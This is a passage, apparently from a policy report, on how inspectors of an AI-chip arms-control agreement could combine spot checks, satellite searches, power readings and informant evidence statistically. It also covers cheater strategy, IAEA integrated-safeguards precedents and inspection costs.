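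To measure reassurance, inspectors would have to test the hypothesis that the state removed 10,000 chips. The p-values are 0.049 for the clean round, 0.37 for the power reading, 0.5 for the search and 0.7 for the quiet year. The usual way to combine them is Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values and works out how often independent tests would give a product that small if the hypothesis were true. The combined p-value is 0.26, so the four results together are weaker evidence against removal than the clean round alone.

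This happens because a p-value of 0.5 or 0.7 is an ordinary result when the hypothesis is true, so in Fisher's method it dilutes the other evidence. Bayes' rule also accounts for how likely the same result would be if the state were honest, and by that comparison the result favors honesty. Fisher's method loses especially much information when a test can only give a yes or no result, as is the case for most of the evidence about hidden chips.

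Dependence is more dangerous because it makes Fisher's method overstate the evidence. If inspectors run one test, get a p-value of 0.05 and enter it twice, the method gives a combined p-value of 0.017. Used this way at the 5% level, the method would have a real error rate of about 9%. *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) warns that neglecting dependence often distorts error rates severely.

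Some methods remain valid however the tests depend on one another. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) describes two. Inspectors can multiply the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.20 in this case, or double the average, which gives 0.81. Both protect the error rate but lose most of the evidence. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) examines how ensuring validity under any dependence makes the threshold for rejecting a hypothesis stricter.

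### E-values

The e-values described earlier, which average at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, can also measure how reassuring a result is. For the hypothesis that the state removed 10,000 chips, a result's e-value is 1 divided by its likelihood ratio. The e-value is about 20 for the clean round, 2 for the search and 1.4 for the quiet year.

*E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) proves that multiplying independent e-values gives a valid e-value, and that averaging them works under any kind of dependence. The product for removed chips is 61. A state that had removed 10,000 chips would have at most a 1 in 61 chance of a product that high. The average of the four e-values is 6.2, far short of the 20 that inspectors would need for a 5% error rate. For never-declared chips, even the product is only 2.9.

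E-values can be multiplied without being fully independent, as long as each is valid given the earlier ones. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) describes a series of laboratories that each ensure this for their own result, and inspectors could do the same. In the example of the signal that repeats half the time, the second e-value would be 1/0.6 = 1.7 instead of 5, and the product would be 8.3, which is 1 divided by the ratio of 0.12.

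The guarantee also depends on knowing how often the search would miss a cheater. If it misses a hidden site 90% of the time, an e-value of 2 for finding nothing averages 1.8 among cheaters, which is above the limit of 1 and therefore invalid. Inspectors who don't know the miss rate would have to use the highest one they consider plausible. If that is 90%, finding nothing would give an e-value of only 1.1.

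| Method | What it needs | Answer in the worked case | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | A prior, likelihood ratios and a model of dependence | 98.0% probability of compliance, or 97.5% with careful and careless cheaters | Gives one exact figure from guessed inputs |
| Dempster–Shafer | Masses from independent sources, but no prior | Compliance between 66% and 100% | Counts repeated evidence twice, and can turn conflict into certainty |
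| Fisher's method | Independent p-values | p = 0.26 for removed chips | Lets weak evidence dilute strong evidence |
| E-values | A reliable upper limit on how often cheaters escape | 61 multiplied or 6.2 averaged, for removed chips | Gives no probability that the state is cheating |

A government deciding whether to stay in an agreement needs a probability, so Bayes' rule fits best. E-values would suit an inspectorate that has to show all members that it keeps to a fixed error rate, because e-values require no prior and inspectors can multiply in new results as they arrive.

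### The cheater chooses the hiding place

A cheater that knows the inspection system will choose the hiding method most likely to get past all of it. A cautious government should therefore calculate the chance of escape for each method and use the highest. To use an average instead, it would have to guess which method a cheater would use.

It has to do this for all the evidence together, because the best way to defeat one kind of evidence may work poorly against another. The table uses the search figures from the earlier example and adds informants. Each site has 20 informed staff, each with a 0.36% chance of reporting in a year.

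| Hiding method | Chance that the search finds nothing | Chance that nobody reports | Chance of escaping both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undisguised site | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| One disguised site | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Ten small sites | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Ten small sites are the hardest for satellites to find, but they need ten times as many people to keep the secret. The cheater would do best with one disguised site, so the correct combined ratio for the search and the quiet year is 0.65. Taking the worst figure from each column would give 0.84, which no available method of hiding achieves.

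The cheater also chooses between removing chips and never declaring them. Removal would escape all the evidence in the worked case less than 2% of the time, so a state that understood the system would leave the chips off the list. If the government assigns all of its 10% suspicion to never-declared chips and uses 0.65, the year's evidence raises the probability of compliance from 90% to 93.4%, rather than 98.0%.

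That figure is pessimistic, not the most likely one. A state may not know what foreign satellites can see or which of its staff will talk, and cheaters make mistakes. Still, a government should know how much of its confidence depends on the other side being careless.

Hiding a site from one kind of evidence can expose it to another, which helps inspectors. Suppose a hidden site either uses the public grid or runs its own gas turbines. Analysts miss a grid-connected site 90% of the time in satellite images and 10% of the time in utility records, and these rates are reversed for a site with turbines. If the two types are equally common, each kind of evidence alone misses half of all sites, and multiplying those rates would suggest that a quarter escape both. In fact only 9% do, whichever type the cheater chooses, because the sites that one kind of evidence tends to miss are the ones the other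 tends to catch.

The ratios will also go out of date. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that commercial demand steadily improves the technologies for hiding a nuclear program, while governments improve detection in bursts, usually after a crisis. They built a model of this competition to explore scenarios, not to predict outcomes. If they are right, a search that missed half of all hidden sites one year could miss more the next with the same effort.

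### Governments that start from different priors

Two governments can draw very different conclusions from the same evidence. The table gives the probability of diversion after the year of clean results, for governments that began with different suspicions. Each column assumes the government fears a different kind of cheating.

| Prior probability of diversion | Removed and never-declared chips equally likely | Never-declared chips nine times as likely | Never-declared chips only, with the best concealment |
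|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 15% | 24% | 39% |

A government that trusted the state from the start ends up putting the chance of cheating below 1% in every column. One that started at 50% still sees a serious chance of cheating, even though both have calculated correctly. GCSP (2007), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, listed differing assessments of evidence as a problem for arms control compliance, separate from disagreements about what a treaty requires.

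More evidence brings such governments' estimates closer only if it is strong. Repeated random checks provide strong evidence about removed chips, but successive quiet years provide much weaker evidence about never-declared ones. The suspicious government would need a combined ratio of about 0.02 to lower its estimate from 50% to 2%. The year's evidence gives a ratio of 0.34 for never-declared chips on the original assumptions and 0.64 with the best concealment.

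An inspectorate could avoid taking sides by publishing likelihood ratios and letting each member government apply them to its own prior. In the worked case, it would report 0.016 for removed chips and 0.34 for never-declared chips. This separates disagreement about the state's intentions from disagreement about the evidence, but governments could still disagree about the evidence. The 0.34 depends on assumptions about how a cheater hides chips, and a suspicious government will probably assume a more skillful cheater.

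*Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence* (Huckett, Irvahn and colleagues, 2024) also separates statistical confidence in nuclear treaty monitoring from the compliance judgments that the US State Department makes. Its model starts from "prior trust" and updates it with monitoring data over time. The paper uses simulated inspections to compare monitoring systems.

### Reporting a range

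A single figure such as 98.0% suggests more precision than two guessed ratios can support. A better report would give the central estimate, the range over plausible assumptions and the assumption that most affects the result. The software that Beaumont and Huth use finds such a range systematically by computing the highest and lowest answers a network can give. It also applies constraints between the inputs, so it would not combine the low visibility of ten small sites with the secrecy of a single site.

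For the worked case, with a prior of 10%, the report could read as follows.

- The probability of compliance is about 98%, and between 93% and 99% under the assumptions considered.
- The low end assumes that the state never declared the chips and used the best available concealment. The high end assumes that a search would find 70% of hidden sites and that half of all covert projects would leak within a year.
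- The chance that the state removed 10,000 declared chips is below 0.1% if inspectors can recognize replicas.
- Almost all the remaining doubt concerns never-declared chips, and more spot checks would not reduce it.

Opponents of an agreement can quote the worst end of a range of estimates. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how this happened with a nuclear test ban. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but how well this would work in practice was uncertain. Opponents chose the assumptions most favorable to evasion and treated any remaining risk as disqualifying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers depended on political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept, as well as on seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban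 underground tests.

Daley proposes that the parties agree on which threats to test before a dispute starts, and that a panel both sides trust publish its conclusions with uncertainty ranges. For chip declarations, the parties would agree in advance which hiding methods are plausible, how the inspectorate will estimate the chance of missing each, and how it will treat signals that share a cause. They could still disagree about whether 93% is good enough, but neither could lower the figure after the inspection by imagining a more skillful cheater.

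## How much sampling other evidence can replace

Spot checks, satellite searches and informants' reports each multiply the odds of diversion by some factor, so one kind of evidence can partly replace another. An inspectorate that searches well for hidden sites could test fewer declared chips and be equally confident. The search's sample equivalent is the number of clean spot checks that would change the odds by the same factor.

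### The exchange rate

If a fraction f of the declared chips is missing, each clean check multiplies the odds of diversion by 1 − f, and m clean checks multiply them by (1 − f)^m. Setting this equal to the likelihood ratio r of the other evidence and taking logarithms gives

sample equivalent = ln(1/r) / (−ln(1 − f))

When f is small, the denominator is close to f, so the sample equivalent is roughly ln(1/r)/f. Evidence with a ratio of 0.2 replaces 160 checks if the state has removed 1% of its chips, and about 1,600 if it has removed 0.1%.

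The formula does not include the prior or the government's target. The table assumes that 1% of chips are missing if the state is cheating and that the other evidence has a ratio of 0.2.

| Prior and target probability of diversion | Checks needed alone | Checks needed with the other evidence | Checks saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 1% | 239 | 79 | 160 |
| 10% to 0.1% | 469 | 309 | 160 |
| 50% to 1% | 458 | 298 | 160 |
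| 10% to 5% | 75 | 0 | 75 |

The last row is an exception because the other evidence alone lowers the probability to 2.2%, which already beats the target.

Other evidence replaces more checks when the checks are less reliable. If inspectors notice only half of the replicas they check, f in the formula becomes f/2 and the same evidence replaces 321 checks.

The rate also changes when nobody knows how many chips are missing. Under the earlier beta distribution, in which a cheating state has removed 1% of its chips on average, evidence with a ratio of 0.2 replaces the first 396 checks. If inspectors have already made 300 clean checks, the same evidence replaces the next 1,596, because any diversion that has escaped so far is probably small and hard to detect by sampling. Other evidence would therefore be most valuable as a supplement to a large sample if its ratio stayed at 0.2 for small diversions,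 but it usually doesn't.

### Small diversions are hard for every method

Under the earlier error model, a power reading that matches the prediction has a ratio of exp(−f²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the prediction error. Substituting this into the exchange rate gives a sample equivalent of about f/(2σ²). The table assumes σ = 3%.

| Share of chips missing | Checks for a 95% detection probability | Checks that a matching power reading replaces |
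|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 299 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 29 | 53 |

Detecting a diversion one-tenth the size takes ten times as many spot checks, and the power reading replaces only a tenth as many, so the share of the sample it replaces falls a hundredfold. That share is (f/(2.45σ))², so a reading with a σ of 3% replaces the whole sample only if at least 7.3% of the chips are missing. In the running example of 10,000 chips, the reading would need a σ of about 0.6% to replace half the sample.

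Metering each site separately helps if the state takes all the chips from one site. With ten equal sites and independent errors, ten readings that match the declarations can replace about 550 spot checks if the state took all 10,000 chips from one site. If it took 1,000 from each, they can replace about 55, or 5.5 if a single shared error instead affects every site.

Searches for hidden sites also replace a smaller share of the checks when the state has removed fewer chips. If a search has a 50% chance of finding a site of 10,000 chips and finds nothing, it replaces 69 of the 299 checks. If the state had removed only 1,000 chips and the search had a 5% chance of finding their site, finding nothing would replace 51 of 2,995 checks.

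In the full worked case, the evidence other than spot checks has these sample equivalents for 10,000 removed chips.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Sample equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Search finds no hidden site | 0.5 | 69 |
| A year without tips | 0.7 | 35 |
| Matching power reading | 0.95 | 5.5 |
| Chip balance closes | 1 | 0 |

Together they are worth about 110 checks, so inspectors could match a 299-check sample with 189 checks. If the state uses the hiding method most likely to escape both the search and the informants, the total falls to about 48. On these assumptions, a year of other evidence replaces between a sixth and just over a third of the sampling.

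### Where no exchange is possible

A clean spot check doesn't change the odds that there are chips that were never declared. Its log-likelihood ratio is zero, so calculating an exchange rate between spot checks and other evidence would require dividing by zero. Even a mediocre search for hidden sites provides more evidence about these chips than any number of spot checks.

The next table uses the earlier prior of 90% compliant, 5% removed chips and 5% never-declared chips. It gives the number of checks needed to reach each level of confidence, first with no other evidence and then with the other four results from the worked case.

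| Target probability of compliance | Spot checks alone | Spot checks with the other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 57 | 0 |
| 94% | 190 | 0 |
| 96% | Out of reach | 0 |
| 97% | Out of reach | 44 |
| 98% | Out of reach | About 260 |
| 99% | Out of reach | Out of reach |

This gives inspectors a reason to move resources from sampling to searching. If they cut the round from 300 checks to 140, confidence in compliance would fall from 98.0% to 97.7%. If they used the saved effort to raise the chance of finding a hidden site from 50% to 70%, confidence would instead rise to 98.6%. Nobody knows how much effort that improvement would take, but it would probably take more than cutting 160 checks would free up.

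### Integrated safeguards

The IAEA has used other evidence to reduce inspections for more than 20 years. Its older rules, the Safeguards Criteria, set how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of facility, given the nuclear material there. The rules were based on the assumption that any state might already have everything else it needed to make a bomb. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the Criteria set a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. For a list of chips with 1% missing, reaching those probabilities would take 23, 69 and 230 checks.

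The agency can relax these rules for a state that has accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. If the agency finds no sign that the state has diverted declared material, and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The state can then move to "integrated safeguards", which usually means fewer routine inspections. The agency reconsiders the conclusion every year.

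The argument for relaxing the rules depends on the steps a cheater would have to take. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) gives the example of a state whose only nuclear facility is a reactor. The state could divert spent fuel, but it would need a secret plant to extract the plutonium. If evidence indicates that no such plant exists, the spent fuel is less of a concern, so inspectors can check it less often. For most spent fuel, the IAEA changed its goal from detecting a loss within three months to detecting it within a year.

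Japan was the first country with a large nuclear industry to make the change. The agency applied integrated safeguards to Japan's ordinary power reactors in September 2004 and to its low-enriched uranium fuel plants in January 2005. It did not relax the timing goal for a Japanese plutonium fuel plant, because a state could turn plutonium into a weapon much faster.

The exchange rate shows how strong the broader conclusion would have to be to make up for such cuts. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that the agency lowered its detection goals as well as its timing goals. Lowering a detection goal from 90% to 50% would raise the likelihood ratio of a clean inspection from 0.1 to 0.5, so the other evidence would need a ratio of 0.2 to compensate. For the timing goals, suppose a state has a 0.5% chance of starting a diversion in any quarter. The probability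 that it has started one since the last inspection is then 0.5% on a quarterly schedule and about 2% on a yearly one. To keep that probability at 0.5% on the yearly schedule, the broader conclusion would have to cut the quarterly chance to about 0.13%.

The IAEA does not publish calculations like these. Its broader conclusion is a yes-or-no judgment, and specialists who tried to quantify general characteristics of states decided they couldn't do so meaningfully. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests that the agency may have relaxed inspections largely to stop additional protocols from raising its costs.

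The agency's budget figures from 2014 show how differently it spends on the three main groups of states.

| Group of states | Number | Share of safeguarded nuclear material | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated safeguards | 53 | 75% | About 50% |
| Additional protocol, no broader conclusion | 54 | 2% | 8% |
| No additional protocol | 55 | 2% | More than 20% |

These figures do not measure the savings from integrated safeguards, because costs do not rise in proportion to the amount of material. The last group also included Iran, which took far more work than expected for its stock of material.

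A 2004 estimate put the savings from integrated safeguards at about 5% of all inspection days, and about 20% for reactors and low-enriched fuel plants. A later regression on IAEA data for 1980–2022 found a much larger effect, about 176 fewer inspection days a year for each additional state under integrated safeguards. For 53 states that would be more than 9,000 days, or over two-thirds of the 13,612 days inspectors spent in the field in one recent year, according to IAEA figures. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis counted inspections instead of days and still included the other explanatory factors. The number of states under integrated safeguards, the number with additional protocols and the amount of nuclear material all grew over time, so 43 years of data probably can't separate their effects.

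The IAEA kept, and in some places expanded, the checks that a state can't predict. It reported that by the end of 2013 it was using short-notice random inspections at 46 facilities and had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50. It said random schemes covered more of the material and deterred diversion better at plants that handle nuclear material in bulk.

This exchange is harder to make with AI chips. Spent fuel can't be used in a bomb until a special plant has reprocessed it, but a removed chip works as soon as someone plugs it in. In that respect, AI chips are closer to the plutonium fuel for which the IAEA declined to relax its checks. The 10,000 chips in the running example could also fit in ten ordinary buildings, so before relaxing their checks, inspectors would have to rule out sites much less conspicuous than a reprocessing plant.

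### Objections to the state-level approach

For countries without a broader conclusion, the IAEA also proposed tailoring inspections to each state as a whole, which it called the state-level concept. Hibbs (2012) reports in *Russia's Safeguards Problem* that the plan had already met objections by late 2012. Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, wrote that the concept drew a "decidedly vitriolic response" when the agency's governing board considered the 2013 report.

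In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Russia's ambassador, Berdennikov (2014), argued that the old rules had resisted political pressure because the type and amount of material determined the inspections. The new approach left more to the agency's staff, who would consider six factors for each state. He called the state's level of cooperation and the agency's experience there subjective. He said a third factor, the state's nuclear fuel cycle and "related technical capabilities", was so vague that almost anything could count.

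He was disputing an IAEA report from two months earlier, August 2014. It said that all six factors are based on facts, that the list is complete and that political considerations play no part. Its examples included delays in shipping samples and the number of unresolved anomalies. Such facts can be objective and still be weak evidence of honesty, because a careful cheater would also send its samples on time. Suppose 95% of honest states and 90% of cheating ones report punctually. A punctual report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 and provides about as much evidence as five spot checks. Good cooperation can make inspections cheaper, but it is a poor reason to accept a lower chance of detection.

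Berdennikov also objected to information from third parties, which can include private individuals as well as governments. He warned that interested parties could plant false allegations and that intelligence services might use the agency to check their own information. He wanted the agency to disclose the origin of all information except its own inspection results, and to defend that information openly before the board. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) thought Russia's questions were good and that the IAEA had to answer them to governments' satisfaction.

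The agency had already said in its August report that such information was a very small part of what it used. It had found some of it credible and some not, and its first step was always to raise the matter with the state. But even a small amount of such information can be important. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason the investigation began. Full disclosure would have protected states from false accusations, but it would also have discouraged such tips, since governments want to keep their sources secret.

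The dispute produced some protections for the inspected states. The IAEA promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations. Its member states then adopted a resolution by consensus that requires a state's agreement on the practical arrangements for inspections on its territory. The agency finished updating its 53 existing state-level approaches in 2016, according to *IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

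People still disagree about whether the IAEA's state-level approach works. *IAEA Safeguards*, a joint paper by Hibbs, Kuchinov and other Russian and American experts, concluded that the approach had made it harder for the agency to reach conclusions and evaluate its own effectiveness. In *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, the Russian delegate told a 2026 conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty that state-level approaches would remain "merely an experiment" until the agency submitted a full report to its board.

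The IAEA says that evaluating states as a whole has exposed undeclared material and activities in several cases. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found no known major failure under agreements with an additional protocol, but it found only a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest verification systems. These findings don't show whether the cuts at declared facilities were safe, because the cuts would have made a diversion there harder to notice.

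### Why a cheater reacts to cuts

The exchange rate assumes the state's behavior is fixed, but a state that learns that spot checks have been cut may change its plans. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, who worked on the mathematics of nuclear safeguards, analyzed inspections as a game in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does.

In a simple version, a state gains G if it diverts chips and nobody notices, and loses L if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is D, diversion is worthwhile when (1 − D) × G is greater than D × L. The state is therefore deterred when

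D > G/(G + L)

| Gain from diversion compared with the loss if caught | Detection probability needed | Spot checks needed if 1% of chips are missing |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 20% | 23 |
| Equal | 50% | 69 |
| Four times as large | 80% | 161 |
| Nine times as large | 90% | 230 |

Suppose a state would gain four times as much from an undetected diversion as it would lose if caught. A round of 299 checks has a 95% chance of detecting the diversion, which deters the state. The government then receives evidence with a ratio of 0.2 and cuts the round to 139 checks, as the exchange rate allows. If the state's behavior stayed the same, the government's estimate would be as reliable as before. But 139 checks have only a 75% chance of detecting the diversion, so the state now expects to gain by cheating.

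Whether the cut is safe depends on whether the other evidence can reveal future diversions. If it comes from a repeated search that would expose 80% of new hidden sites, and the state knows this, the total detection probability is still 95%. If it comes from archived satellite images or a long record of good behavior, it adds nothing to the chance of catching a diversion that starts tomorrow. Secret intelligence deters a state only to the extent that the state suspects it exists. An inspectorate should therefore reduce its sampling only if it will keep receiving new evidence from other sources and the state expects this.

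Another reason inspectors can't rely on a good record is that each side adjusts to the other. If inspectors never check, the state gains by diverting chips, but if they always check, the state complies and they are tempted to save money by skipping rounds. The stable outcome is for inspectors to check at random, just often enough to make diversion unprofitable. How often that is depends on what the state could gain or lose, not on its record.

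If a cheater would gain as much from going undetected as it would lose from being caught, inspectors would need to run a round of 299 checks in about 53% of periods, an average of 157 checks per period. They could deter cheating equally well with 69 checks in every period. Small, regular rounds are more efficient because the first few dozen checks add the most to the chance of detection.

Inspectors do better still if they can commit in advance, because they can publish a checking rate just above the threshold, which leaves the state no reason to cheat. Publishing the number of checks is therefore safe if the state can't predict which chips inspectors will test, or when, but publishing exemptions is dangerous. Suppose the imaginary state's chips are at ten equal sites and inspectors make seven random checks at each, enough for a roughly even chance of noticing 10,000 chips missing from any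 one site. Exempting nine sites because their power readings match would save 63 checks, but the state could then take chips from any of the nine and run heaters in their place to keep the readings the same.

Deterrence can require far fewer random checks than reassurance. Assume that a state's gain from an undetected diversion is proportional to the number of chips removed, and that removing 1% would gain it as much as it would lose if caught. Then 100 checks deter a diversion of any size. If the state removes only 0.1%, it gains a tenth of what it would lose if caught, so a 9.1% chance of detection is enough to deter it, and 100 checks give a 9.5% chance. A 95% chance of detecting the same diversion would require 2,995 checks.

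This result depends on a full penalty for a single missing chip. In practice, inspectors would often attribute one empty slot to a late inventory update. The gain also might not be proportional to the number of missing chips, since a cluster slightly too small for one dangerous training run could be worth very little compared with one just large enough.

### What the checks cost

Spot checks on AI chips would probably be cheap. CNAS's estimate for its proposed program works out to about $330–400 per inspection. If 1% of chips are missing, evidence with a ratio of 0.2 replaces 160 checks, which would cost about $53,000–64,000.

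The IAEA's costs suggest that this may be optimistic. Its regular safeguards budget that year was about €138.6 million, or roughly €10,000 for each day an inspector spent in the field, including headquarters, laboratories and equipment. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks a year, an inspector would do four or five each working day, so a check would cost around €2,300 and 160 checks about €360,000. That is still much less than the $2.5–12.5 million a year that Avellar and Grunewald estimated for their timing servers.

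A government would usually buy a satellite search or an informant program to find chips that were never declared, and the smaller spot-check sample would be a side benefit. Detecting tiny diversions takes more spot checks, and a 2,995-check round would cost about $1.1 million at CNAS's rate. But diversions that small also leave little trace in power readings or satellite images, so other evidence would save little of that money.

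Spot checks also interrupt work and bring foreign inspectors close to valuable secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* roughly estimates that the direct costs of inspecting AI data centers, including interruptions, would be below or roughly similar to those states have accepted for nuclear inspections. Nuclear negotiators worried about industrial espionage, so states escorted inspectors and checked the equipment they brought in. When American and Russian inspectors counted warheads, the host covered the front of the missile with soft material that showed the number of objects but hid their design.

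The alternatives to spot checks also reduce privacy. A power meter stays on site all year, and detailed readings can reveal when a company is training a model, although hourly averages would be enough to compare with a chip list. Trade records expose customers and prices. States with an additional protocol must tell the IAEA about their whole nuclear fuel cycle, allow short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site and accept environmental sampling beyond declared locations. These states gave up more privacy before the IAEA reduced their routine inspections. A state that wanted fewer spot checks on its chips would probably have to accept visits to suspicious undeclared buildings.

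Random checks also have a political advantage, because any member of an agreement can see how inspectors drew the sample. Russia complained to the IAEA about discretion, not about inspections as such. A chip inspectorate could leave less room for such complaints by using a formula to set one minimum number of random checks for all states, and using other evidence only to adjust the number above that minimum. In the worked case, with gain and loss equal, the minimum would be 69. Other evidence would replace 48 to 110 of the 299 checks, leaving 189 to 251, still well above the minimum. At CNAS's rate, this would save about $16,000 to $44,000 a round, which is too little to justify a dispute over whose intelligence supported the cut.
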